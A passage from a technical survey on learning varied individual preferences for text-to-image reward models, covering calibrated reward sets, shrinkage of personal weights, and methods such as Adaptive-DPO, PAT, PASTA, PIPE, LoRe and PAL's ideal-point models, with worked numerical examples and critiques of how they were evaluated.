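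The researchers build the set one reward at a time. They fit the first reward to the vote shares, subtract the current set's predictions from the true shares, and train the next reward on what remains. After each addition they readjust the weights. They tested this on four text datasets, training each reward from an 8-billion-parameter language model. People had voted in three of the datasets (MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a collection of Reddit summaries), while the ten "annotators" in the fourth, PersonalLLM, were reward models. On all four, between two and four rewards together had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single reward voting yes or no could have, and the improvement levelled off at about six rewards.

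That is a lenient standard, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a probability instead of a yes or no. Its gap of 0.32 predicts the 58% share exactly. The set has an advantage when a developer optimises the rewards. Maximising a single score produces only warm images, but a developer can train a separate generator on each member of a calibrated set. Software can then show the user one image from each generator, or pick a generator at random in proportion to the weights. Halpern and colleagues mention text-to-image generation as a suitable use, but they tested no images. PAMELA would be a natural place to try this because it has many raters per image.

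Calibration on pairs doesn't ensure that the right share of rewards ranks each image first among three or more, and the rewards in the set needn't resemble any real person's preferences. The method also assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference on every pair. In the population where everyone leans only slightly toward warm, it would still produce a 58% camp and a 42% camp.

### What a second vote reveals

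A better training method cannot remove that last problem, because single votes look the same in both populations. The populations do differ in how often people agree with themselves, and the full pattern of answers shows why. Suppose each person answers two equivalent pairs, for example a warm and a cool castle and then a warm and a cool forest. (If the same pair appeared twice, people might remember their answer.) Someone in group A picks warm both times with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and someone in group B with probability $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so the probability across the population is $0.6 \times 0.81 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.49$. The other combinations follow in the same way.

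| Two answers from one person | Groups A and B | Everyone leans slightly to warm |
|---|---|---|
| Warm both times | 49.0% | 33.6% |
| Cool both times | 33.0% | 17.6% |
| One of each | 18.0% | 48.7% |
| Same choice both times | 82.0% | 51.3% |

The two populations differ only in how each person's answers correlate with one another. With 100 people, the random error in the bottom row is about 5 percentage points, so a difference of 31 points would be unmistakable.

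*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this for language models. It covers M-estimators, which choose a model by minimising an average loss over the data. Nearly all reward training works this way. With anonymous votes, no such method can reliably estimate how much preferences vary between people, however many votes it has. Having two choices labelled as coming from the same person, for each person, is enough to make the estimate possible.

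Two votes per person are enough to measure how much preferences vary, but not to determine their full distribution. An even split between people who pick warm 97% of the time and people who pick it 19% of the time would give the same table as groups A and B. A third vote would barely distinguish the two populations, since 44% of people would pick warm all three times in the 60/40 population and 46% would in the even one. Estimating the size of each group therefore takes far more data than detecting that groups exist.

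Developers can also ask people to rank three images instead of comparing two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone can be insufficient when unknown groups have different preferences, and that three-way preferences can help. A ranking of three images provides three comparisons known to come from the same person. Splitting it into separate anonymous pairs, a common step in preparing training data, loses that link. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies what remains ambiguous when people can't choose a tie. Disagreement could then reflect lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by the forced choice, or both.

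### What stronger assumptions can add

We can learn more from anonymous votes if we assume more about each voter. Suppose there are two types of voter, and each follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. For $n$ images, there are $2n-1$ unknowns: $n-1$ meaningful scores for each type, plus the proportion of voters who belong to one type. For each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, the votes give the share of voters who prefer one image to the other. Four images give only six shares for seven unknowns, but five give ten shares for nine unknowns, so a solution becomes possible.

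*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) shows that such two-type mixtures are generically identifiable, meaning that exact vote shares determine the scores and the sizes of the types, except in cases so rare that randomly chosen values would almost never produce one. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, reports an explicit example by Zhao and Xia of a mixture that the votes do not determine. This is compatible with the 2022 result, which allows for such exceptions.

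This method is of limited use for image rewards because its information comes entirely from small departures from the curve that a single Bradley-Terry model would produce. In the 60/40 example, the best single set of scores misses the three vote shares by only about two percentage points each. Measuring such differences takes thousands of votes per pair, and most image datasets have one or a few. The method may also find types that don't exist if people don't follow the logistic curve exactly. A network that shares features across prompts can pool many small departures, but then the result also depends on the features. Recording an anonymous user number with each vote, as Pick-a-Pic does, is easier and requires much weaker assumptions.

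### Adaptive-DPO: giving minority votes less weight

One line of work on images instead tries to reduce the influence of minority votes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Preferences Diverge* that some votes against the consensus are mistakes, such as a vote for an image that is plainly worse and doesn't fit its prompt, while others express what they call valid but niche preferences. In one example, a Pick-a-Pic user had chosen between two images for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". When the researchers showed the pair to 25 people, 18 preferred the image the user had rejected.

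Their method, Adaptive-DPO, treats both kinds alike. It builds on Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for diffusion models, and keeps $M$ copies of the generator from different stages of training. For each comparison, every copy $m$ has a margin $\ell_m$, which is positive if training has moved that copy towards the image that the voter chose. The method then computes

$$u = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m(\ell_m)}_{\text{instability}} \times \underbrace{\Big(1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(\rho\,\ell_m)\Big)}_{\text{disagreement with the vote}}, \qquad W = \frac{1}{1 + k_1 u}$$

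Here $\rho$ and $k_1$ are constants, and $W$ is the weight of the comparison in the loss. A vote gets little weight if the copies tend to favour the other image and their margins also fluctuate. With $k_1 = 10$, the value used for the smaller generator, $u = 0.1$ halves the weight. A further term in the loss pushes the generator harder on votes with a low $u$. The paper calls the two factors "inter-annotator stability" and "intra-annotator confidence", but both describe the generator's own training and use no information about annotators.

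To test the method, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2, which has about 959,000 comparisons. They also reversed a random share of the labels to imitate minority votes. The table gives the average ImageReward score of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored −0.15 before fine-tuning.

| Labels reversed at random | Diffusion-DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
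|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Diffusion-DPO lost about half of its improvement over the original generator when a fifth of the labels were reversed. Adaptive-DPO lost much less, and the share of reversed labels rose with $u$, so the measure does detect random errors. With the original labels, the gain on SDXL was smaller, from 0.87 to 0.95. Training took 32 hours instead of 25.

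The experiment doesn't show whether the method helps with real minority votes. A reversed label is an error by construction, unrelated to what the images look like or who was voting, whereas a minority taste is related to both. The experiment also measured success with PickScore, ImageReward, HPS and an aesthetic score, which are all population rewards, so a generator that ignores minority tastes should do well even if every discarded vote was sincere. Nor are these scores very reliable measures of quality here. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the winning images gave an ImageReward score of 0.31, almost twice that of Diffusion-DPO, although Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting images as low in quality.

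The 60/40 example shows what happens if the premise is wrong. Suppose the method halves the weight of every vote for the cool image and leaves the other votes unchanged. The warm image's effective share rises from 58% to 73%, and its lead rises from 0.32 to about 1. Group B's members made no mistakes, but the generator now learns from weighted votes that make the population look much less divided than it is.

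The premise seems right for visible faults but is weakest for style, especially in Pick-a-Pic, whose users were judging images they had requested. If 7 people out of 25 share a user's choice, it is hard to call that choice an error. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it is one; they aim to match the general public. Siding with the majority is a defensible goal for a generator that must give everybody the same image, but choosing that goal is a decision about whom to serve, and a better score from a population reward can't justify it.

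Pick-a-Pic's user IDs would let researchers test directly how many of the down-weighted votes are errors. If the votes express tastes rather than errors, they should help predict the same users' later choices.

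## Estimating preference weights for each person

When each vote is recorded with a user number, as in Pick-a-Pic, a developer can estimate one person's own reward as well as the spread of tastes in a population. Most people give far too few votes to train a separate network for each of them, so developers usually use one network for everyone. It scores each image on dimensions such as saturation and realism, and an image's scores are the same for all users. Only the preference weights, which set how much a person's reward rises with each dimension, differ between people.

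### Shared scores and personal weights

Write $s(x,c)$ for the list of an image's $k$ scores and $w_u$ for user $u$'s weights. The reward multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

$$r_u(x,c) = w_u \cdot s(x,c) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{uj}\, s_j(x,c)$$

The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability of a choice:

$$P(u \text{ chooses } x_1 \text{ over } x_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(w_u \cdot [s(x_1,c) - s(x_2,c)]\big)$$

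Mixed logit has the same expression inside its integral, but it estimates only the distribution of weights in the population, not each person's weights.

Suppose Ana's weights are 1.5 for saturation and 0.5 for realism, and Ben's are 0.2 and 1.2. Image A is one unit more saturated than image B and one unit less realistic, so the score difference is $(1, -1)$. The weighted difference is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ for Ana and $0.2 - 1.2 = -1$ for Ben. Their average weights are $(0.85, 0.85)$, which give a weighted difference of zero.

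| Weights | A is more saturated but less realistic | A is better on both |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (1.5, 0.5) | picks A 73% of the time | 88% |
| Ben (0.2, 1.2) | 27% | 80% |
| Their average (0.85, 0.85) | 50% | 85% |

Ana and Ben both like saturation and realism, so they mostly agree when one image is better on both, and the averaged weights predict their choices well. They disagree when they have to give up one quality for the other, and the averaged weights then give each image an even chance of being preferred.

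To estimate someone's weights, the computer looks for those that make the person's $m_u$ recorded choices most probable, minus a penalty for large weights:

$$\hat w_u = \arg\max_{w} \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{m_u} \log \sigma(w \cdot \Delta s_i) \;-\; \gamma \|w\|^2 \Big\}$$

Here $\Delta s_i$ is the chosen image's scores minus the rejected image's, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each vote moves the weights in the direction of $\Delta s_i$. If Ana's weights start at zero and she picks A, her saturation weight rises and her realism weight falls, although she likes realism. Any weights whose difference is 1, such as $(2.5, 1.5)$, predict the same 73% on this pair. Only pairs that differ in other ways can correct the mistake.

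The penalty is necessary because each person casts few votes. With 20 votes and 50 weights, some set of weights will almost always reproduce every choice, even if the person tossed a coin each time. Multiplying those weights by ten makes the recorded choices even more probable, so without a penalty, fitting would increase the weights without limit.

### Shrinkage towards the population

A penalty on the weights themselves pulls them towards zero, and zero weights predict 50% on every pair. The population's average taste is a better guess about someone who has hardly voted. Mixed-effects models use it by splitting each person's weights into a population part $G$ and a personal deviation $b_u$:

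$$w_u = G + b_u$$

Training estimates $G$ and all the deviations together, and the penalty $\gamma_b \|b_u\|^2$ applies only to the deviations. Using this penalty amounts to assuming that the deviations follow a normal distribution around zero. If people differ little, the spread of that distribution is small and the penalty should be strong.

The effect, known as shrinkage, is easiest to see with a single dimension. Take the 60/40 example again, with warmth as the only score and one unit of warmth between the two images in each pair. The population weight is then 0.32. A new user from group B has a weight of −2.2, so she picks the warm image 10% of the time. Suppose the penalty assumes deviations with a standard deviation of 1, so $\gamma_b = 0.5$. If she picks the warm image $v$ times in $n$ pairs, her estimated weight satisfies

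$$v - n\,\sigma(w) = 2\gamma_b\,(w - G)$$

The left-hand side is the difference between her actual and predicted warm picks. The right-hand side is the pull towards the population, which doesn't grow with the number of votes.

| Votes | Warm picks | Estimated weight | Predicted chance of picking warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 58% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.14 | 46% |
| 10 | 1 | −1.13 | 24% |
| 100 | 10 | −1.97 | 12% |

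The penalty keeps her first vote from sending the weight to minus infinity and the prediction to 0%. Instead, one vote moves the prediction by 12 percentage points, and a hundred votes bring it close to the true value. When there are many dimensions, her votes about warmth leave her weights on unrelated dimensions close to the population's weights.

Shrinkage is less accurate for people with unusual tastes. After ten votes, nine of them for the warm image, a member of group A gets a prediction of 80%, 10 points from the truth. The prediction for the user from group B is still 14 points off, because her tastes are further from the average.

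### PAT's fifty dimensions

*Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) applies this model to images in a system called PAT. The researchers build the shared dimensions and fit the weights in five steps.

1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a language model that takes images as input, marks which of about 512 visual attributes appear in each of 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images. The list comes from ViPer, an earlier personalization method, and covers 21 categories such as art style, colour palette and mood.
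2. An autoencoder compresses each image's 512 labels into 50 numbers. It consists of one network that does the compressing and another that tries to restore the original labels, so attributes that usually occur together can share a number.
3. An evaluator learns to produce 50 scores directly from an image and its prompt. It is a small network on top of SigLIP, an image-text encoder that stays fixed. Its training set has about 36,000 pairs of images.
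4. With the evaluator fixed, the computer fits each user's weights, split into $G$ and $b_u$.
5. With the weights fixed, it adjusts the evaluator to predict the users' choices better. Steps 4 and 5 then alternate.

Training the evaluator in step 3 aims to make all 50 scores higher for the image that the voter preferred. It also aims to make each score follow its own compressed attribute, but only on the third of pairs that differ most in that attribute. Each dimension is therefore partly a measure of style and partly a version of a population reward. The two aims conflict where most people dislike an attribute. Because each dimension blends many attributes, a large weight on one dimension can't be read as a statement such as "likes watercolours".

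A small experiment in the same paper also shows that fitted weights can predict choices well even when they are wrong. The researchers invented five users with known weights on five existing scores, including colourfulness, HPS v2 and PickScore, and labelled each pair without noise. After 100 training pairs, the fitted weights predicted 89% to 91% of new choices, compared with 77% to 82% for the best single score. But one user's true weight of 0.22 on PickScore was fitted as 0.44, and a true weight of 0.11 on an aesthetic score was fitted as zero. Scores that rise and fall together can replace one another with little loss of accuracy. With 50 dimensions and real, inconsistent voters, individual weights will be even less reliable.

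### PAT's accuracy on real users

For the main test, the researchers took the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most comparisons, held out 50 of each user's pairs and trained on the rest. They repeated this with three different splits. The table gives pairwise accuracy with 50 dimensions.

| Version | All 631 users | Users with 31 to 60 training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full PAT | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Without joint estimation of $G$ and $b_u$ | 76.7% | 76.4% |
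| Without alternating fits | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Without either | 74.0% | 74.7% |
| Same weights for everyone | 69.5% | 69.3% |
| Same weights for everyone, no alternating fits | 65.9% | 65.1% |

Personal weights make the largest difference, 7.6 points on average. The researchers also grouped users by number of training pairs: 66 had 11 to 20, 55 had 21 to 30, 120 had 31 to 60 and 390 had more than 60. The gain over shared weights ranged from 5.5 to 7.9 points across the groups. Given the overall average, the smallest gain must have been among users with 30 pairs or fewer.

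Estimating $G$ and $b_u$ jointly adds little. It gained 1.1 points for users with 21 to 30 pairs, 0.7 for those with 31 to 60, and nothing for those with the fewest, whom shrinkage should help most. But the version without joint estimation also shrinks each person's weights towards a fitted population vector, so the comparison measures only the benefit of joint estimation and doesn't show whether shrinkage helps people with few pairs.

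A small amount of shrinkage worked best. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% with a penalty of 0.03 and fell to 74.7% with a penalty of 1. Accuracy also rose from 75.3% with 20 dimensions to 77.1% with 50, but didn't improve further up to 100. The autoencoder was slightly more accurate than simpler compression methods. Principal component analysis, a standard linear method, reached 76.6%, and averaging groups of correlated attributes reached 75.4%.

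### Repeated prompts in training and test pairs

These users are far from typical, since each had made at least 61 choices and most had made more than 110. Regular users may have firmer tastes than people who try the application once, or they may be working on a single project for weeks. All 631 were also seen users, meaning that the evaluator was trained partly on their pairs, so the test doesn't show how well PAT would do for somebody new. The comparison by amount of data is also weaker because the four groups consist of different people. Hiding some of the heaviest users' votes would have measured the effect of more data more cleanly.

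More seriously, the same prompts probably appear in both a user's training pairs and their test pairs. The version of Pick-a-Pic that Kirstain and colleagues used to train PickScore has only 37,523 prompts, or about 16 comparisons per prompt. *Personalize at Test Time* describes holding out pairs but doesn't mention keeping prompts separate. Suppose a user has 150 pairs, of which 50 are randomly chosen for the test. Even if a prompt had only three pairs, a test pair from that prompt would have an 89% chance of sharing it with a training pair, and with 16 pairs per prompt this would be practically certain.

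The training and held-out data can also share images. Since Pick-a-Pic's application replaces only the losing image, one picture of a castle may beat five others in a row. If four of those comparisons are in the training data, the evaluator can learn during the alternating fits that this picture wins, and then predict the fifth result correctly without having learned anything about taste. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, warn of the same problem with text. If responses to one prompt are on both sides of the split, a trained model can memorise the winners, an advantage that an untrained baseline lacks.

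Memorised winners could raise the accuracy of both shared and personal weights, but what a user had in mind for a prompt helps personal weights more. If someone wants a dark, ruined castle and rejects bright ones a dozen times in an evening, their fitted weights will include a preference for darkness. Those weights will then predict the held-out castle pairs correctly, even if the same person prefers bright colours in everything else. Shared weights can hardly reflect this preference, because they have to fit 631 people.

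The 7.6-point gain therefore probably reflects both the user's lasting taste and their intentions for particular prompts. How much each contributes is unknown, but Pick-a-Pic has the data needed to measure this by holding out whole prompts. Maerten and colleagues measured a gain of only two points on PAMELA, but their new users had given much less data, so the difference between the studies has more than one possible cause.

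### Generating images with the fitted weights

PAT also uses the personal rewards to generate images. It leaves Stable Diffusion 3.5 unchanged and adjusts the starting noise over 30 steps to raise the user's reward, much as ReNO does in tests of population rewards. PAT compares ten of these images for each of the 631 users with images generated without personalization.

GPT-5.5 judged the images because the original users weren't available. For each user, it wrote a short profile of their taste based on ten image pairs and the user's recorded choices. It then used the profile to choose between a personalized image and an ordinary one, with no label showing which was which.

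| Method | Wins against the unpersonalised generator |
|---|---|
| PAT | 63.0% |
| PPD | 58.5% |
| Written taste profile added to the prompt | 55.7% |

*Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced PPD, which fine-tunes a generator to follow individual users' preferences. PAT's researchers reproduced PPD themselves. PPD and the written profiles each used four of the user's past pairs, while PAT had at least 11, so some of PAT's lead may come from the extra information.

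PickScore rated PAT's image higher in 48% of the comparisons, HPS in 52% and an aesthetic predictor in 45%, so PAT's images didn't win by being better in general. This is evidence that the personal reward had an effect that a population reward wouldn't have had.

It's less clear that the users would have liked the result. If GPT-5.5 identified the user's real preference 80% of the time and made its mistakes at random, a measured win rate of 63% would understate a true rate of about 72%. But its mistakes may favour PAT. The instructions for writing the profile list 21 visual aspects, apparently the same 21 categories that supply PAT's attributes, so the judge looks for the kind of difference that PAT is built to produce. The instructions also rule out image quality, although a real user would notice a distorted hand. Asking GPT-5.5 to predict the users' recorded choices on further pairs would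 show how far to trust its profiles. A study with new participants would be better, because they could judge the images made for them, as six of PAMELA's raters did.

### Strong tastes and consistent choices

Suppose a third user, Cleo, has weights of $(3, 1)$, twice Ana's. She ranks any set of images in the same order as Ana, but she picks image A over image B 88% of the time, compared with Ana's 73%. Her larger weights could mean that she cares more about saturation and realism, or that she cares as much as Ana does and answers more carefully.

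Votes can't separate these explanations. Let $t_u$ be the strength of a person's tastes and $\mu_u$ the consistency of their answers, which is high when there is little random error. The choice probability is then

$$P(u \text{ chooses } x_1 \text{ over } x_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(\mu_u\, t_u \cdot \Delta s\big)$$

The fitted weights $w_u$ are the product $\mu_u t_u$, so doubling $t_u$ and halving $\mu_u$ leaves every prediction unchanged. Asking Cleo about the same pair again would measure her weights 88% more precisely, but it wouldn't separate $\mu_u$ from $t_u$.

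Economists call $\mu_u$ the scale, and some have built models to separate differences in scale from differences in taste. Hess and Rose, in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, accept that people differ in scale but call attempts to separate these differences from differences in taste "misguided". Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, show that mixed logit already allows for differences in scale if its weights can be correlated with one another. A person with a high scale has large weights on everything, so differences in scale make the weights correlated.

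Shrinkage also affects the length of the weight vector. The user from group B had an estimated weight of −0.14 after one vote and −1.97 after a hundred, although her taste had not changed. A short vector can therefore result from mild tastes, careless answers or too few votes.

The length of a person's weight vector doesn't affect which image ranks highest for them, so PAT's pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on it. The ratios between weights don't depend on it either, because the scale cancels out. Ana would give up three units of realism for one of saturation, however carefully she votes. But length matters in fine-tuning with a KL penalty, where doubling a user's weights has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

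It also matters when several people have to share an image. If a developer adds up Ben's and Cleo's rewards, and image A leads by 2 for Cleo and trails by 1 for Ben, A wins. That's reasonable if Cleo cares more, but not if Ben's margin is smaller only because he voted on a small phone screen. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length removes the effect of carelessness, but assumes that everyone cares equally. To avoid that assumption, a developer would need to ask a different kind of question, such as how long each person would wait for the image they prefer.

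### PASTA and PIPE: user types as dimensions

The shared dimensions can also be the rewards of typical users instead of visual attributes. The score on dimension 7 is then how much a user of type 7 would like the image.

Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, developed user types for PASTA, an assistant that helps users refine a prompt over five turns. At each turn, PASTA offers four columns of images, each column made from a different elaboration of the prompt, and the user picks a column. To predict these picks, they gave each user type its own small network on top of CLIP and estimated the types by expectation-maximisation. They trained first on existing preference datasets, including Pick-a-Pic, and then on more than 7,000 five-turn sessions by about 100 paid raters.

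Accuracy in predicting the raters' choices rose with the number of types up to about 16, then levelled off at around 70%. With 32 types, the highest-scoring images differed visibly from type to type. Some types gave higher scores to animals and others to food, so they seem to represent tastes in subject as well as style.

The same user model simulated over 30,000 further sessions for training the assistant. An assistant trained only on simulated sessions did slightly worse with human raters than the ordinary language model it started from. One trained on real sessions did better, and one trained on both did best. The raters also compared final images, and Nabati and colleagues report an 85% relative improvement over the ordinary language model. If this means raters chose PASTA's images 1.85 times as often as the ordinary model's, they chose PASTA's in about 65% of comparisons. The relative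 improvement was 20% with Flux.1, a generator PASTA hadn't trained with.

In PASTA's user model, each person belongs to exactly one type. A 60% probability of type 7 reflects uncertainty about which type the person is, and it moves towards 0% or 100% as more votes come in. The model therefore never properly fits someone whose taste lies halfway between two types.

*PIPE*, a 2026 ICML paper by Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with PASTA's, allows for users whose tastes fall between types. It treats a user's reward as a linear combination of $K$ base user types and estimates the weights by logistic regression on the user's pairwise choices, which is equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry model. The weights of a user halfway between types settle at intermediate values.

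Unlike PAT, PIPE changes the generator. The generator receives the user's weights through an IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a diffusion model take another input besides the prompt, and is trained to use them with Diffusion-DPO. This requires more training in advance but avoids PAT's 30 optimisation steps for every image. PIPE's images won 66.2% of comparisons with those of the original SDXL generator and 63.2% of comparisons with PPD's. Ryu and colleagues describe the images as aligned with individual reward functions, which is a weaker claim than saying that the users preferred them. These win rates can't be compared with PAT's 63.0%, which comes from a different generator and a different way of judging.

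### LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition

Language model researchers have developed the same algebra, starting from recommender systems. Rewards can be written as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. With 1,000 users and 10,000 items, the table has ten million cells, and the votes cover very few of them. If ten shared dimensions explain everyone's rewards, the table is low-rank, meaning it is the product of two much smaller tables. One holds ten weights per user and the other holds ten scores per item, which leaves 110,000 numbers to estimate.

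*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to chatbot responses. There are too many possible responses to list in a table, so a network computes each response's scores from its text. Training fits this network and the seen users' weights together from the votes, without a list of attributes like PAT's. For an unseen user, the network stays fixed and only the weights are fitted. One version of PAL, which describes users by their ideal points, is a special case of this model.

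LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In the 60/40 example, a single warmth score would be useless because nobody could give it a negative weight. LoRe would need a second score that rises as images get cooler. Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this with text and artificial users who had opposite tastes. With one dimension, LoRe was right 51% of the time, while their method, which allows negative weights, was right 89% of the time. With two dimensions, LoRe also reached 89%.

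Eldagla and colleagues designed their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to find out how much the population and the individual each contribute. Like PAT, it splits the weights into a population part and a personal deviation. The individual dimensions don't reveal these contributions, because one can mix them in any proportions and adjust everyone's weights to compensate without changing any prediction. The population's reward and each person's reward stay the same under such mixing, so they analyse only those.

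Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71% of choices on PRISM for both seen and unseen users, while a reward shared by everyone reached 64% for seen users and 61% for unseen ones. LoRe had fewer than four examples per user, which is seldom enough to learn that much about a person's preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues examined the released code, they found that it put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected responses but not the chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. After they corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the level of the reward model it had started from. They say that LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected the published figures. Eldagla and colleagues didn't repeat LoRe's test on summaries of Reddit posts, where it scored 66.5% against 63.7% for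 a shared reward, so that smaller gain remains uncertain.

They then applied their own method to 200 users of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. They held out whole conversation turns instead of single pairs. The fitted model was three points more accurate than the original reward model, but the gain came from the population part, since setting every personal deviation to zero changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Removing the penalty on the deviations didn't help, nor did keeping only users with at least 200 pairs. For unseen users with five examples each, personal weights were 1.2 points worse than the population's. They found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

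Their method can find personal tastes when they exist in a suitable form. For 60 artificial users who often disagreed, rewards fitted to each user were 91% accurate, while a single shared reward was 52% accurate. When the researchers planted two opposing tastes in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Even so, the method's failure on real votes doesn't prove that people have the same taste in chatbot answers, because the text scores came from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and that training may have removed the features on which people differ. PAT's attributes describe how an image looks, so they are more likely to preserve such features.

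This may be why personal weights gained 7.6 points on images and nothing on text, though the different ways of splitting the data may also explain it. Eldagla and colleagues ran a test that would help decide between these explanations. They predicted each person's held-out choices using the weights of another user chosen at random. For their artificial users, a person's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another user's, but on the real text data there was no difference. The same comparison could be made with PAT's fitted weights, holding out whole prompts so that what the model memorised about particular prompts isn't counted as taste.

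## Ideal points and prototype tastes

A preference weight makes the reward rise or fall steadily with a score. Ana has a positive weight on saturation, so her favourite image would be the most saturated one the generator can make. Many tastes don't work like this. For example, someone may find grey images dull and neon ones garish, and like those in between.

Suppose this person sees three images that differ only in saturation, at levels 0, 1 and 2, and prefers the middle one to the other two. Preferring it to the muted image implies a positive weight on saturation, but preferring it to the vivid one implies a negative weight, so no single weight fits both choices. The fitted weight would be near zero, which wrongly implies that the person is indifferent to saturation.

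### Coombs's ideal point model

The psychologist Clyde Coombs developed an alternative in the early 1950s. In his model, each person has an ideal point, the place in a space of images that they like most, and picks whichever of two images is closer to it. A National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) describes the model as part of his search for formal structures hidden in psychological data.

Modern versions allow for inconsistent answers. If $a_u$ is user $u$'s ideal point, the reward falls as the squared distance from it grows:

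$$r_u(x) = -\|x - a_u\|^2$$

Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(u \text{ chooses } x_1 \text{ over } x_2) = \sigma\big(\|x_2 - a_u\|^2 - \|x_1 - a_u\|^2\big)$$

Take the three images again, and two people. Dora's ideal saturation is 0.8 and Emil's is 2.2.

| | Dora (0.8) | Emil (2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the muted image (0) | −0.64 | −4.84 |
| Reward for the moderate image (1) | −0.04 | −1.44 |
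| Reward for the vivid image (2) | −1.44 | −0.04 |
| Picks moderate over muted | 65% | 97% |
| Picks moderate over vivid | 80% | 20% |

Dora likes the moderate image best, but no weight on saturation would rank it first. Emil prefers more saturation throughout this range, so a positive weight would rank the three images correctly for him. It would fail only for images well beyond his ideal point.

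In one dimension, the difference between the two squared distances simplifies to

$$2\,(x_1 - x_2)\left(a_u - \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}\right)$$

The sign of the difference in reward between two images depends on whether the ideal point is above or below the midpoint between them, so each vote is evidence about which side it is on. When Dora picks moderate over vivid, her ideal point is probably below 1.5, and when she picks moderate over muted, it is probably above 0.5.

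The model is still closely related to a weighted sum. For saturation $s$, the reward is $-(s - a_u)^2 = 2a_u s - s^2 - a_u^2$, and the last term cancels when one compares two images. This leaves a weighted sum of saturation and its square, with the weight on the square fixed at −1 for everyone. A weighted-sum model with many learned dimensions could therefore reproduce Dora's taste if one of those dimensions happened to bend at the right saturation, whereas the ideal point model has that curve built in.

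### PAL's shared space and its prototypes

To use ideal points for images, developers need a space in which distance reflects what viewers care about. An encoder's own space may not be suitable, since it might place a dark picture and a bright picture of the same castle close together. PAL, the system that Chen and colleagues built, uses people's votes to train a small network $f$, shared by all users, that transforms the encoder's output so that distances match their choices.

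A separate ideal point for every person would still take as many numbers as the encoder's output has dimensions, often hundreds. PAL instead learns $K$ prototypes, $p_1$ to $p_K$, and describes each person as a blend of them:

$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\, p_k, \qquad w_{uk} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk} = 1$$

If the prototypes have ideal saturations of 0.5 and 2.5, Dora's weights are 85% and 15%, and Emil's are 15% and 85%. These weights show where a person's taste lies between the prototypes, whereas PASTA's percentages express uncertainty about the person's type.

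PAL has two versions. PAL-A uses distance directly:

$$r_u(x,c) = -\|f(x,c) - f(a_u)\|^2$$

Chen and colleagues' formula omits the minus sign, so lower values are better. The network takes both the prompt and the image as input, but each person's ideal point stays the same across prompts. This assumption is restrictive, because the same person may like images of fog to be muted and images of carnivals to be vivid.

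PAL-B lets the ideal depend on the prompt. Each prototype is now a network $g_k$ that takes the prompt and returns the direction in which its favourite images lie:

$$z_u(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\, g_k(c), \qquad r_u(x,c) = f(x)\cdot z_u(c)$$

All images have length one in the shared space, so they lie on a sphere. For a given person and prompt, ranking them by this product is the same as ranking them by how close they are to $z_u(c)$, so PAL-B is still an ideal point model. Multiplying out the sum gives another reading of it:

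$$r_u(x,c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,\big[f(x)\cdot g_k(c)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the score that prototype $k$ would give the image, so PAL-B is also a weighted sum of shared dimensions, with the same restriction on the weights as LoRe.

Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because PAL-A takes more work to train well. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a fixed encoder, PAL-B predicted 80% of choices and PAL-A predicted 53%. A different encoder raised PAL-A to 73%, so PAL-A depends heavily on the quality of the encoder's embedding space.

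### Training PAL and placing a new user

PAL trains on pairwise comparisons that record who voted, but it needs no information about groups. For PAL-B, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with random values for the shared network, the prototype networks and every user's weights.
2. Take a random batch of comparisons from different users.
3. For each comparison, blend the prototypes using the voter's current weights, and score both images.
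4. Compute a loss that is small if the chosen image scores well above the rejected one.
5. Adjust the shared network, the prototypes and the voter's weights to reduce the loss.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new batches.

Each person's weights come from a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Everyone's votes train the shared network and the prototypes, but only Dora's votes train Dora's weights.

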